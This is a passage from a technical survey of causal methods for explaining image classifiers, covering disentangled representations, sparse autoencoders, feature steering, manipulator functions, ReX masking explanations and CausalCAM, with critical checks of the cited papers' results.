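Additional information can rule out the mixed codes. If two images differ only in the water level, by 1, then only $z_2$ changes in the correct code, whereas both coordinates change by 0.71 in the rotated code. Given that only one factor changed, a method can therefore reject the rotated code. If someone also records that this factor was the water level, the method can label $z_2$ accordingly. In this linear example, one known intervention on each factor is enough to find all the directions. A curved code could be correct in one region and mixed in another, so checking it requires interventions across the whole range of values.

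Träuble and colleagues corrected the finished Shapes3D models using labels for both factors on 100 images, which reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels only reduced it to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better and often separated the factors completely, even when they were strongly correlated. The results were similar when the pairs came from an interventional distribution. They cite an earlier proof that pairs are enough to separate uncorrelated factors if the method is given the number of factors that differ, even if it isn't told which ones.

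| Information available | Result | Availability for an ordinary bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images with independent factors | Infinitely many codes fit equally well | Factors in photographs are usually correlated |
| Images with correlated factors | A mixed code fits best, if the model's coordinates are independent | Classifiers do not usually require independent coordinates |
| Factor labels on some images | Much less mixing in simple rendered scenes | People can add labels after training |
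| Pairs that differ in one factor | Often complete separation in rendered scenes | Requires edited images or suitable video |
| Known interventions on each factor | Separate coordinates with known meanings, in the linear example | Requires a way to change one factor at a time |

An already trained classifier meets few of these conditions. It learned from single photographs labeled by species, and nothing in its training required it to keep every factor, whereas the models of Locatello and Träuble had to reconstruct the whole image. Network B in the bird example responds only to water, so it may have discarded the beak entirely and have no beak direction to find.

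Labels added later can also mislead. An investigator can use them to train a probe, a small model that predicts a factor from the network's activations. Suppose network B's activations encode only whether the picture shows water. A probe that predicts "beak" whenever it detects water is still right for 900 of the 1,000 pictures. Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. For the strongest claims, they require investigators to intervene on the feature and measure a change in the network's behaviour.

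Pairs and known interventions avoid this mistake, but they require someone to change one factor in an image without changing the others, which is the original difficulty. With such a pair, an investigator can measure the factor's effect directly by running the classifier on both images. Finding the internal variable is still useful if it lets the investigator intervene on photographs that have no pair.

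### Modules in image generators

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, do not rely on statistical independence. Hair colour and skin colour are correlated because they have common causes, but an image generator may be able to change one without the other. Besserve and colleagues call a group of units modular if any values the group can take are compatible with any values the remaining units can take. This is Woodward's independent fixability, applied to groups of units inside a network.

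They search for such groups in four steps:

1. Generate two images and store the activation maps of a middle layer for each.
2. Replace one activation map of the first image with the corresponding map of the second, and let the generator finish the picture.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of images, and record how much each pixel changes on average.
4. Group the activation maps that affect similar areas of the picture, then swap whole groups.

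On celebrity portraits, one generator's maps formed three groups, which mainly controlled the background, the face and the hair. When Besserve and colleagues repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of the maps, more than 90% of the assignments agreed, but agreement fell considerably with four groups. Swapping the face group moved one person's features into another portrait and preserved the hair. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, could combine a koala picture and a teddy bear picture into a teddy bear in a tree.

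This is direct evidence that some networks contain groups of units that can be changed separately, but the groups are coarse and depend on the network. Another generator, trained on tightly cropped faces, had one group for hair and two for different parts of the face. The method also groups units by which area of the picture they affect. Besserve and colleagues proved that it finds the correct groups in a toy model where each group affects some area that no other group does. A beak's shape and colour affect the same pixels, so the method would probably put them in one group. The method also can't be applied directly to a classifier, because a classifier's output is a list of scores and has no areas to compare.

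### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition in a network that has already been trained. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b)\big), \qquad h \approx D z + b',$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $D$ is a feature's direction, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is its strength. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ to make the reconstruction error small. In the example with two units, a successful autoencoder would recover all three directions without anyone labelling a beak.

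*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier uses of the method on image-only networks and applies it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 32,768 possible features, with at most 32 active at a time. One feature responded to the coloured tiles of a puzzle but not to the background. The method provides a long list of candidate variables, each with a location in the picture and a direction along which to intervene.

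The list of features a sparse autoencoder learns, called its dictionary, can change from one training run to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

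Later results show that agreement depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. *Aligned Training* (2026) improved agreement by linking the weights that detect each feature to the weights that reconstruct it. It also attributes the stability of an earlier design, the archetypal autoencoder, to the runs sharing starting values. Agreement between runs is therefore informative only if they started independently.

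Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that reappeared across runs. Different runs can produce the same plane with different axes, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. An intervention on the whole plane could then be reproducible even though an intervention on any one axis is not.

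This evidence on stability comes mainly from language models, and the figures may differ for images. Zhou suspects that visual features are harder to separate because each patch of an image combines texture and lighting with the object it shows. The network may not use a feature even if it is stable and easy to describe. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

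### Steering one set of features or two

Zhou also tested whether interventions on features can be combined. The main test used pictures of coloured shapes on a grid, with seven types of question. Zhou selected one set of features that were especially active for a particular type of question (the pattern set) and another that distinguished complex reasoning from plain captioning (the global set). The intervention multiplies the strength of every feature in the chosen set $S$ by a factor $\lambda$:

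$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} (\lambda - 1)\, z_j D_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 1,500 questions from each dataset. Zhou chose the features on the grid pictures and reused them unchanged for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Pattern set, λ = 2 | Both sets, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid pictures | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| NLVR2 | +2.54 | −6.29 |
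| VSR | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR | +1.53 | −2.68 |

Setting the pattern set to zero changed 57% of the model's answers, and setting both sets to zero changed 77%. Zhou concludes that each set helps on its own but the two interfere when combined, and attributes the interference to their average directions being partly opposed (cosine −0.33).

The comparison does not support this conclusion. According to the formula, a factor of 2 doubles the features and a factor of 0.5 halves them. Zhou chose these values to make the overall change in the activations about the same size, but the first intervention strengthens one set and the second weakens both. Weakening useful features could lower accuracy even without interference. Zhou also does not show that strengthening the global set alone helps.

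The control experiments raise further doubts. When Zhou shuffled which features belonged to which set, the combined intervention still changed 14.73% of answers, the same share as with the original sets, although accuracy fell by 0.67 points instead of 1.67. In an earlier layer, accuracy fell by 16 points at a scaling factor of 1, where the formula implies no change. Something other than the scaling must have caused this drop, perhaps imperfect reconstruction by the autoencoder.

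A fairer test would apply the same factor to set $A$, to set $B$ and to both, and compare the resulting changes in the output:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta_{A \text{ and } B} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ should have no features in common. An interaction of zero would mean that their effects add up. A nonzero interaction would not prove that the features are unsuitable as causal variables, because the effects of separate variables can depend on each other. For example, beak and water are separate variables, but they interact in a network that outputs "spoonbill" for either one. In the two-unit example, however, removing the beak's direction lowered the water reading itself, so that intervention did not isolate a separate variable.

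## Finding causes by editing or masking the image

An investigator who can't find a variable for the beak in the image or the network can still feed the network altered images and record its outputs. Two lines of work build causal explanations from these records alone. One looks for the smallest edit that changes the output, and the other looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the output.

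### Two bars and a hidden cause

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* deals with the visual causes of a "target behaviour" $T$, which can be a person's answer, the firing of a nerve cell or a robot's movement. In its main example, two hidden coins decide what an image contains. If the coin $H_1$ lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if $H_2$ lands heads, it has a horizontal bar. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and directly on $H_1$:

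$$\text{vertical bar} \leftarrow H_1 \rightarrow T \leftarrow \text{horizontal bar} \leftarrow H_2.$$

The vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour without causing it. Suppose that $T$ occurs with a probability of 0.1, plus 0.5 if the image has a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if $H_1$ landed heads. An image that someone merely observes carries information about the coin, but an image that someone puts there does not:

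$$P(T \mid I = i) = \sum_h P(T \mid i, h)\,P(h \mid i), \qquad P(T \mid man(I = i)) = \sum_h P(T \mid i, h)\,P(h).$$

The manipulation $man(I = i)$ replaces the image and leaves the coins alone, so $H_1$ keeps its even odds.

| Image contains | Probability of $T$ when the image is observed | Probability of $T$ when someone puts the image there |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
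| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The **observational partition** groups images that predict the behaviour $T$ with the same probability, which gives four classes here. The **causal partition** groups images that produce $T$ with the same probability, which gives two. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause of $T$ as the variable that indicates an image's causal class, in this example whether a horizontal bar is present. They define the spurious correlate as the variable that distinguishes observational classes within a causal class, here whether a vertical bar is present. Together, these two variables retain everything in the image that helps to predict $T$.

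### Why a few experiments are enough

Nobody can measure the effect of every possible image, but the Causal Coarsening Theorem greatly reduces how many need testing. In almost all models of this kind with a given observational partition, the causal partition merges observational classes but never splits one. In these models, all the images in an observational class have the same effect on the behaviour, so testing one of them is enough. The bar example needs four experiments, each of which shows one image many times and counts how often the behaviour follows.

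The exceptions are coincidences. Suppose that the horizontal bar and the coin each add 0.4 to the probability of $T$. Then $T$ has probability 0.5 given either an image with only a vertical bar or an image with only a horizontal bar, so the two images share an observational class, although they produce $T$ with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. An investigator who tested one of them would assign the wrong effect to the other. The proof shows that this is rare, because two images with different effects give equal predictions only if the model's probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation, and the solutions have volume zero in the space of all possible probabilities, just as a line has no area in a square.

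The guarantee is weaker with limited data. An investigator with a few hundred observations cannot distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51, and so may put two images in the same observational class when their predictions, and possibly their effects, differ.

Chalupka and colleagues use the theorem to train a network $C$ that predicts the effect of any image:

1. Take images already sorted into observational classes, and pick one from each class.
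2. Show each of these images to the person, animal or machine under study and estimate its effect.
3. Assign the same effect to every other image in its class.
4. Train the network on all the images with their assigned effects.

They then learn a **manipulator function**, which takes an image $i$ and a desired effect $k$ and returns the closest image with that effect:

$$M_C(i, k) = \arg\min_{i' :\, C(i') = k} d(i, i').$$

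In their experiments, $d$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values. The learning proceeds in rounds:

1. Train the network $C$ on the images whose effects are known.
2. Choose some images at random, and give each a target effect $\hat{c}$ that differs from its own.
3. For each image $i$, search for an image $j$ that minimises $(1 - \alpha)\,|C(j) - \hat{c}| + \alpha\, d(i, j)$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large edits.
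4. Show the edited images to the system under study and record their true effects.
5. Add these images to the training data and begin the next round.

On the bar images, almost 40% of the edits failed in the first round, because the network predicted a change in the behaviour that did not occur. By the twentieth round, about 6% failed. The edits added or removed horizontal bars, left the vertical bars unchanged and disturbed fewer irrelevant pixels than before.

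In a further experiment on handwritten digits, the behaviour was a person's judgement of whether an image showed a particular digit, such as a 7. In each round, ten networks edited 1,000 digits each. Five crowd workers labelled each edited image, and the majority vote determined its label. The error fell again, but this time the edits became larger. Making a person see a 9 as a 0 requires removing and adding whole pen strokes, whereas a much smaller edit can change a network's prediction.

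### When the behaviour is a network's output

Sani and colleagues considered using manipulator functions to explain a trained classifier but decided against it. A classifier's output depends only on the image, so no hidden variable influences both the image and the output. The output is the same whether an image is observed or set by intervention, so the observational and causal partitions coincide. The "visual cause" of the label "spoonbill" is then the set of images that the network labels "spoonbill". For network A, every image in that set shows a beak, but the partition doesn't single out the beak. The investigator would still have to look through the images and guess what they have in common.

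The bars show what changes when a network replaces the original behaviour. Suppose a network trained on observed images to predict $T$ learns the four observed probabilities exactly. Painting a vertical bar on an empty image raises the network's output from 0.1 to 0.4, although the probability of $T$ itself stays at 0.25. The vertical bar is a cause of the network's output, as the water is for network B, so the partitions correctly coincide for the network. But the theory separated the two bars by comparing the partitions, so it can't separate them for the network.

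For the same reason, the definition of an intervention is weaker for a classifier. For the original behaviour, an edit that changes the visual cause must also keep the spurious correlate at its old value. A classifier has no spurious correlate in this sense, so any image with the desired output satisfies the definition.

The manipulator then selects the closest such image, which may look the same as the original. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the label changes once the score falls by 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the score lowers it by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, and the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. Repainting a beak of 500 pixels, with a change of 0.5 in each, gives a distance of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.5^2} \approx 11$. The manipulator therefore selects the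 invisible shift, known as an adversarial perturbation, which changes the label without removing the bird's beak.

Chalupka and colleagues suggest that their training procedure could make a network more robust against such perturbations. When people judge the edited digits, an invisible change does not alter their answers, so the next round of training corrects the network. This correction is absent when the classifier itself is the system under study, because the perturbation changes the classifier's output and the procedure counts that as a success.

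Visible edits can go wrong too, because the manipulator is not required to keep other factors fixed. Suppose a horizontal bar crosses a vertical one in a 10 by 10 image. Whitening any of the horizontal bar's ten pixels breaks it, so ten edits tie for the smallest. Whitening the pixel where the bars cross also breaks the vertical bar, and the manipulator's definition allows it to return that edit. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest image is only a heuristic for leaving everything else unchanged.

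The edited image also has limited use as an explanation. Sani and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an oriole in which some pixels have changed. The changes may not match any part of the bird's anatomy, in which case nobody can name them and look for the same feature in other photographs.

### Actual causes

Masking methods hide most of the image and test whether the rest is enough. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, connect this idea to the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of one particular event. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

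1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some change to these facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of these facts satisfies condition 2.

Holding other variables fixed matters when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the simple test of whether removing it changes the outcome. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

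For an image classifier, Chockler and Halpern start from a model with two levels, the pixels and the output, and no arrows between pixels, so holding other pixels at their actual values makes no difference. An actual cause is then a minimal set of pixels whose change would alter the label. If a network outputs "spoonbill" when an image shows a beak or water, and a photograph shows both, the actual cause is the beak and the water together, because removing only one of them leaves the label unchanged.

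Chockler and Halpern define an explanation as a minimal set of pixel values that is sufficient for the label, meaning that it guarantees the label in every image under consideration. At least one of its pixels must also belong to an actual cause. In the same photograph, the beak and the water are therefore each an explanation. A 2021 definition by Mothilal and colleagues would accept only the two together. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable because a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

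### Responsibility in a picture with four regions

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, simplify this definition and built a tool, ReX, that computes explanations approximately. The variable $V_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed masking colour covers it. The output variable $O$ is 1 if the network gives the partly masked image the same label as the original. An explanation is a set of pixels $E$ for which

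$$O = 1 \quad \text{after} \quad do(V_E = 1) \text{ on a fully masked image},$$

while no smaller part of $E$ achieves this. A pixel's **degree of responsibility** is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it. The same definition works for larger regions.

Suppose we cut a photograph of a spoonbill into four regions, which show the base of the bill (1), its broad tip (2), water (3) and the bird's legs (4). The network outputs "spoonbill" if regions 1 and 2 are visible, or if regions 2, 3 and 4 are. We can mask the picture in 16 ways.

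| Visible regions | Combinations tested | Combinations that keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| One | 4 | None |
| Two | 6 | {1, 2} |
| Three | 4 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4} |
| Four | 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

Every combination that includes both 1 and 2 keeps the label, but {1, 2} is the only minimal one among them. The other minimal combination is {2, 3, 4}. Regions 1 and 2 each have a responsibility of 1/2, because the smallest explanation containing each of them has two regions. Regions 3 and 4 each have a responsibility of 1/3.

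The two halves of the bill have equal scores, but masking region 2 in the full photograph changes the label because every explanation includes that region, while masking region 1 leaves the label unchanged because {2, 3, 4} is still visible. The scores are equal because they measure how few regions are enough to produce the label, whereas masking one region of the full photograph tests whether that region is necessary.

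The mathematics behind ReX confirms this reading. Chockler and colleagues prove that hiding an explanation's pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not receiving the label. The actual causes of the label in the full photograph can be different sets. In the example, they are region 2 alone, regions 1 and 3 together, and regions 1 and 4 together.

The paper also mixes up the two readings. In its description of the scoring algorithm, a region scores $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other regions that must be masked before masking this region changes the label. That formula measures necessity and gives region 2 a score of 1 and each of the others 1/2, which disagrees with the paper's own definition. It is therefore best to treat a high value on a responsibility map as a guide for the search and the final region as the tested result.

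### How ReX searches

Trying every combination is impossible for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. Chockler and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. ReX uses an approximation:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles, and compute each rectangle's responsibility.
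3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label, and cut its rectangles into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, leave one fully visible while cutting up the other, then swap them.
4. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat with 20 different random starting cuts, and average the results to rank all the pixels.
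6. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal the pixels in ranked order until the original label returns.

The revealed pixels are sufficient by construction, because the last step tests them on the network. They may not be minimal, since the ranking can put an unnecessary pixel ahead of a necessary one. The number of network runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. The search relies on important pixels lying inside important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say this held in practice, though an adversarial image could break it.

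They compared ReX with up to eight other methods on three networks and four collections of images. To compare sizes fairly, they applied step 6 to every method's map. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph that some of the methods had to reveal. ConvNext is a recent convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the image.

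| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX found the smallest regions on every network and collection. The paper's main figure of 3% to 5% of the image holds for ResNet-50 and ConvNext, but the averages on the transformer ranged from 14% to 22%. ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total, compared with 4 for Grad-CAM. RISE took about 10 seconds to produce its map alone.

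The other measures favour ReX less consistently. ReX had the best insertion scores on ResNet-50, with 1.11 on ImageNet photographs against 1.01 for Grad-CAM, but on the transformer LIME scored higher than ReX on all four collections. (Scores can exceed 1 because they are relative to the network's confidence in the full image.) In the VOC2012 collection, 64% of ReX's region on ResNet-50 lay inside the outline people had drawn around the object, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. In another collection, ECSSD, Grad-CAM was ahead with 67% to 62%. Such outlines are weak evidence anyway, for the reason Petsiuk and colleagues gave.

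Chockler and colleagues tested the methods on photographs with a known irrelevant region, a black patch pasted where it did not change the label. On ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's region lay outside the patch, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP still scored 92%, even though it had to reveal two thirds of the image on average. This suggests that the patches were small and that a random choice of pixels would also have scored around 90%, which would put ReX only about 7 percentage points above chance.

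ReX did poorly on deletion, where lower scores are better. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.34, while the best method scored 0.10. Chockler and colleagues argue that the deletion score reflects how many sufficient regions a picture contains. One photograph of a starfish had four separate regions that were each enough for the label, so the network's confidence stayed high until most of them were removed. The deletion score was 0.32 for this picture and 0.10 for a picture of a bison with a single important region. This is consistent with the earlier example of a network for which either a beak or water is enough.

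### Setting regions independently

In the two-level model, setting one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption as an accurate description of images, not merely a convenience, because covering part of a photograph doesn't alter the rest and the result is still a valid picture. They add that the assumption may fail for networks that first predict named concepts and then classify from those. Chockler and Halpern were less confident, writing that there may well be causal connections between pixels, that current methods ignore them, and that good explanations will have to take them into account.

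The disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the intervention changes the picture or the scene. Pixels are independent when it changes the picture, because software can set each one separately, but not when it changes the scene, where altering the spoonbill's bill would also alter its reflection. ReX's results describe how the network responds to altered pictures, and they may be wrong about how it would have responded if the bird had been different.

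### The masking colour

An explanation from ReX also depends on the masking colour. If the colour is a blue-green that network B treats as water, the fully masked image already receives the label "spoonbill", so the explanation is by definition the empty set. With a grey mask, the explanation for the same network and photograph is a patch of water. A mostly grey picture is also unlike the images the network was trained on.

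*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) masks one region at a time and measures how much the network's error grows. Schwab and Karlen call this causal in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, for whom one variable causes another if leaving out the first makes predictions of the second worse. They face the same choice of what to put in the masked region. They use zeros or the average value across the dataset, and note that a fill-in based on the region's usual distribution could be more principled. Their measure also misses regions that can substitute for each other. For the network that accepts a beak or water, both regions score 0 in a picture that shows both, because masking one leaves the other visible. ReX avoids this mistake because it tests combinations of regions.

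Plain surroundings also leave out contrary evidence. A network might label a flat bill "spoonbill" unless a flamingo's curved neck is also visible. The bill is then sufficient for the label against a grey background but not in a photograph that also shows the neck. One could require a region to be sufficient whatever surrounds it, as Chockler and Halpern's definition does if every image is under consideration. Chockler and colleagues decided against this because Anchors, an earlier method of this kind, gave much less intuitive explanations of images.

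Labels that report an absence are especially hard to explain. If a network labels a brain scan "no tumour", a blank image may well get the same label, and the explanation under ReX's definition is then the empty set. Chockler and Halpern point out that existing tools build explanations from a ranking of pixels, and no ranking is obvious when a tumour could be anywhere. They propose using medical knowledge instead. If the smallest possible tumour has a known size, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that size would rule out a tumour everywhere. But this works only if the network responds as the medical argument assumes, which would need testing.

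### A region is not a factor

Even a perfect search would return only a set of pixels. In a photograph of a bus, ReX found that the area around the rear tyre was enough for the network to output the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only together with a small piece of the rear one. These findings were tested on the network, but like the spoonbill's heat map, they do not show whether the network responded to the tyre's round shape, its dark colour or the bodywork above it.

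Very small regions can make the naming harder. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 3% of the image is about 1,500 pixels, or a square patch roughly 39 pixels wide. A patch that size on a wing may contain a few feathers and an edge, and a person may not recognise it as part of a bird. An investigator can still use the region to decide where to edit next, for example by changing the feathers' colour but keeping their pattern.

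## Separating object from context and fitting a small causal model

A coarser way to get from regions to factors is to divide each photograph into an object and its surroundings and ask which the network relied on. Some researchers call the object's features causal and the rest context. Others build a small structural causal model, either from this division or with variables taken from the network's activations or people's labels.

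### Wheels, asphalt and shadows

Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, classify a network's features separately by location and by causal direction. An object feature activates mostly inside a box drawn around the object, and a context feature activates mostly outside it. A causal feature causes the object's presence in the scene, while an anticausal feature is caused by the object's presence. For example, a bridge is a cause of the presence of a car on it, because the car could not stay where it was if someone removed the bridge, but the bridge would remain if someone removed the car.

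A car's wheels are inside the bounding box and anticausal, because the car's presence causes theirs. Asphalt is outside the box and causal, because cars go where there are roads. The car's shadow is also outside the box, but it is anticausal. A classifier might respond to any of the three, regardless of the feature's location or its causal relation to the car.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues used only existing photographs to test whether location and causal direction are related. They first trained a small network to infer from a scatterplot which of two variables causes the other. Suppose $y$ is $x$ plus independent noise, and both $x$ and the noise are spread evenly over a limited range. When $x$ is predicted from $y$, the size of the errors depends on $y$, which is a sign that the direction is wrong. The network learned such signs from artificial data and then gave the right direction for 79%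 of a standard collection of real pairs, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

They applied it to 512 features of an image network and the scores for 20 object classes. For each class, they picked the 1% of features that looked most causal and the 1% that looked most anticausal, then blacked out the object and measured how much each feature changed. The anticausal features changed more in all 20 classes. When they took the top 20% of features instead, this held in 16 classes. They found no consistent relationship between causal features and context.

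Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of the first result arising by chance at about one in a million. This estimate treats the 20 classes as independent, although they share the same 512 features and many photographs contain several objects. They also state that blacking out pixels, which they used only to locate the features, is not an intervention on the scene.

### CausalCAM

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021), in *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification*, cite that paper for the idea that causal features lie within the object's body and context features surround it. This merges the two classifications and reverses the original result, in which features inside the box tended to be anticausal. The error has little effect on their method, CausalCAM, because its definitions don't use location. They define causal features as those whose presence makes the decision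 $P$ more likely and whose absence makes it less likely. Context features help distinguish $P$ from a rival class $Q$ without necessarily causing $P$.

In a network with two classes, these definitions overlap. The probability of $P$ normally depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any feature the network uses to tell $P$ from $Q$ also changes the probability of $P$.

The method assumes that a Grad-CAM map $\mathcal{G}_P$ shows the union of the causal features $C_P$ and the context features $B_P$. Removing the context should leave the causal features that are not also context:

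$$\mathcal{G}_P = C_P \cup B_P, \qquad C_P \setminus B_P = \mathcal{G}_P - B_P.$$

Nobody can observe $B_P$ directly, so Prabhushankar and AlRegib estimate it from three contrast maps. They compute each map as in Grad-CAM, but use the gradient of a loss that compares the network's scores with a chosen target. We write $\mathcal{K}$ for these maps, and a bar means "not".

| Map | Target for $(P, Q)$ | Question | Intended content |
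|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{K}_{P,Q}$ | (1, 1) | Why P or Q? | Approximately all features |
| $\mathcal{K}_{\overline{P},\overline{Q}}$ | (0, 0) | Why neither P nor Q? | Features that support neither class |
| $\mathcal{K}_{P,\overline{P}}$ | (1, 0) | Why not P with 100% confidence? | Causal features that the network has not resolved |

The estimate of the context is

$$B_P = \mathcal{K}_{P,Q} - \mathcal{K}_{\overline{P},\overline{Q}} - \mathcal{K}_{P,\overline{P}},$$

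and substituting it gives

$$C_P \setminus B_P = \mathcal{G}_P - \big[\mathcal{K}_{P,Q} - \mathcal{K}_{\overline{P},\overline{Q}} - \mathcal{K}_{P,\overline{P}}\big].$$

In practice, the method combines the weights of the activation maps $A^k$ and not the finished pictures:

$$C_P \setminus B_P = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \big[\alpha_k - \beta_k^{11} + \beta_k^{00} + \beta_k^{10}\big] A^k\Big).$$

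Here $\alpha_k$ is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight, and each $\beta_k$ is the normalised weight from the contrast map whose target appears in the superscript, so $\beta_k^{11}$ belongs to the target (1, 1). Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute the minus sign to the direction of the gradients, which makes sense for the gradient of a loss because it points towards larger errors. But the printed formula also negates $\alpha_k$, which comes from a class score, and negating that weight normally highlights evidence against the class.

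The set equation estimates the context correctly only if the third map contains every causal feature. Suppose a picture contains a beak and a pink body, both causal, along with water as context and sky that supports neither class, and the network has resolved the beak but not the body. Removing the sky and the body from the full set leaves the beak and the water as the estimated "context". Subtracting these from the Grad-CAM map leaves only the body, so the method discards the beak even though it is causal.

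The method is practical only for problems with few classes, because it needs one backward pass through the network for every combination of classes, or $2^N$ passes for $N$ classes. Two classes require 4 passes, ten require 1,024, and the 50 species in FunnyBirds would require about $10^{15}$.

### The test on lung scans

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested CausalCAM on 349 CT scans from patients with COVID-19 and 463 from patients without it. They adapted the deletion and insertion tests to measure accuracy instead of probability, because the probability in a two-class network rarely falls far even when most of the image is gone. They also compared how many bits Huffman coding, a standard compression method, needs for the masked and full scans. They report that, on average, CausalCAM's regions needed 15% fewer bits than Grad-CAM's and gave 3% higher accuracy.

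To test whether the regions also matter to other networks, they made masks with one network and gave the masked scans to four others. The mask keeps the pixels above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, so the test measures whether the marked region is sufficient, although they call it deletion. Five thresholds and four networks gave 20 comparisons for each source of masks. The averages and counts below come from their printed results.

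| Masks made with | Bits kept: Grad-CAM | Bits kept: CausalCAM | Accuracy: Grad-CAM | Accuracy: CausalCAM | CausalCAM's wins, ties and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55% | 40% | 63.5% | 67.7% | 19, 0, 1 |
| ResNet-34 | 66% | 48% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 7, 2, 11 |

The paper reports 19 wins for ResNet-18, which matches its table. For ResNet-34 it reports 10 wins out of 20, but the table shows 7 wins and 2 ties, which total only 9.

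However, these counts are somewhat unfair to CausalCAM, because Grad-CAM keeps more of the scan at the same threshold. With the ResNet-34 masks, the two methods keep almost the same number of bits at three pairs of thresholds. At those pairs, CausalCAM is more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons, and all three losses are on ResNet-50. The evidence therefore favours CausalCAM for finding compact regions that are sufficient for the diagnosis, but it is not strong, because the comparisons reuse the same scans. The printed accuracies are all multiples of 1/203, which suggests a test set of 203 scans. If so, three of the 19 wins with ResNet-18 masks were by a single scan.

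The regions were sometimes useless to a human reader. The COVID scan on which both methods missed the diseased area comes from this study. CausalCAM marked its bottom right corner. Prabhushankar and AlRegib conclude that context features make an explanation interpretable, while causal features help the classification. Their results don't establish this, because the corner might contain a real cue that doctors overlook, an artefact of the scanner, or a shape that the network responds to only when the rest of the scan is black.

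### Whether subtracting maps can establish a cause

CausalCAM computes its maps without interventions. Prabhushankar and AlRegib justify this by saying that interventions can be long, complex, unethical or impossible, and they give COVID scans as an example. That is a good reason not to intervene on the patient, but it does not apply to the scan, which anyone can edit and run through the network again without affecting the patient. Prabhushankar and AlRegib do this themselves when they mask pixels in their tests.

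The four maps also contain less information than they appear to. A contrast loss depends on the image only through the two scores, $y_P$ and $y_Q$, so by the chain rule every contrast weight has the form

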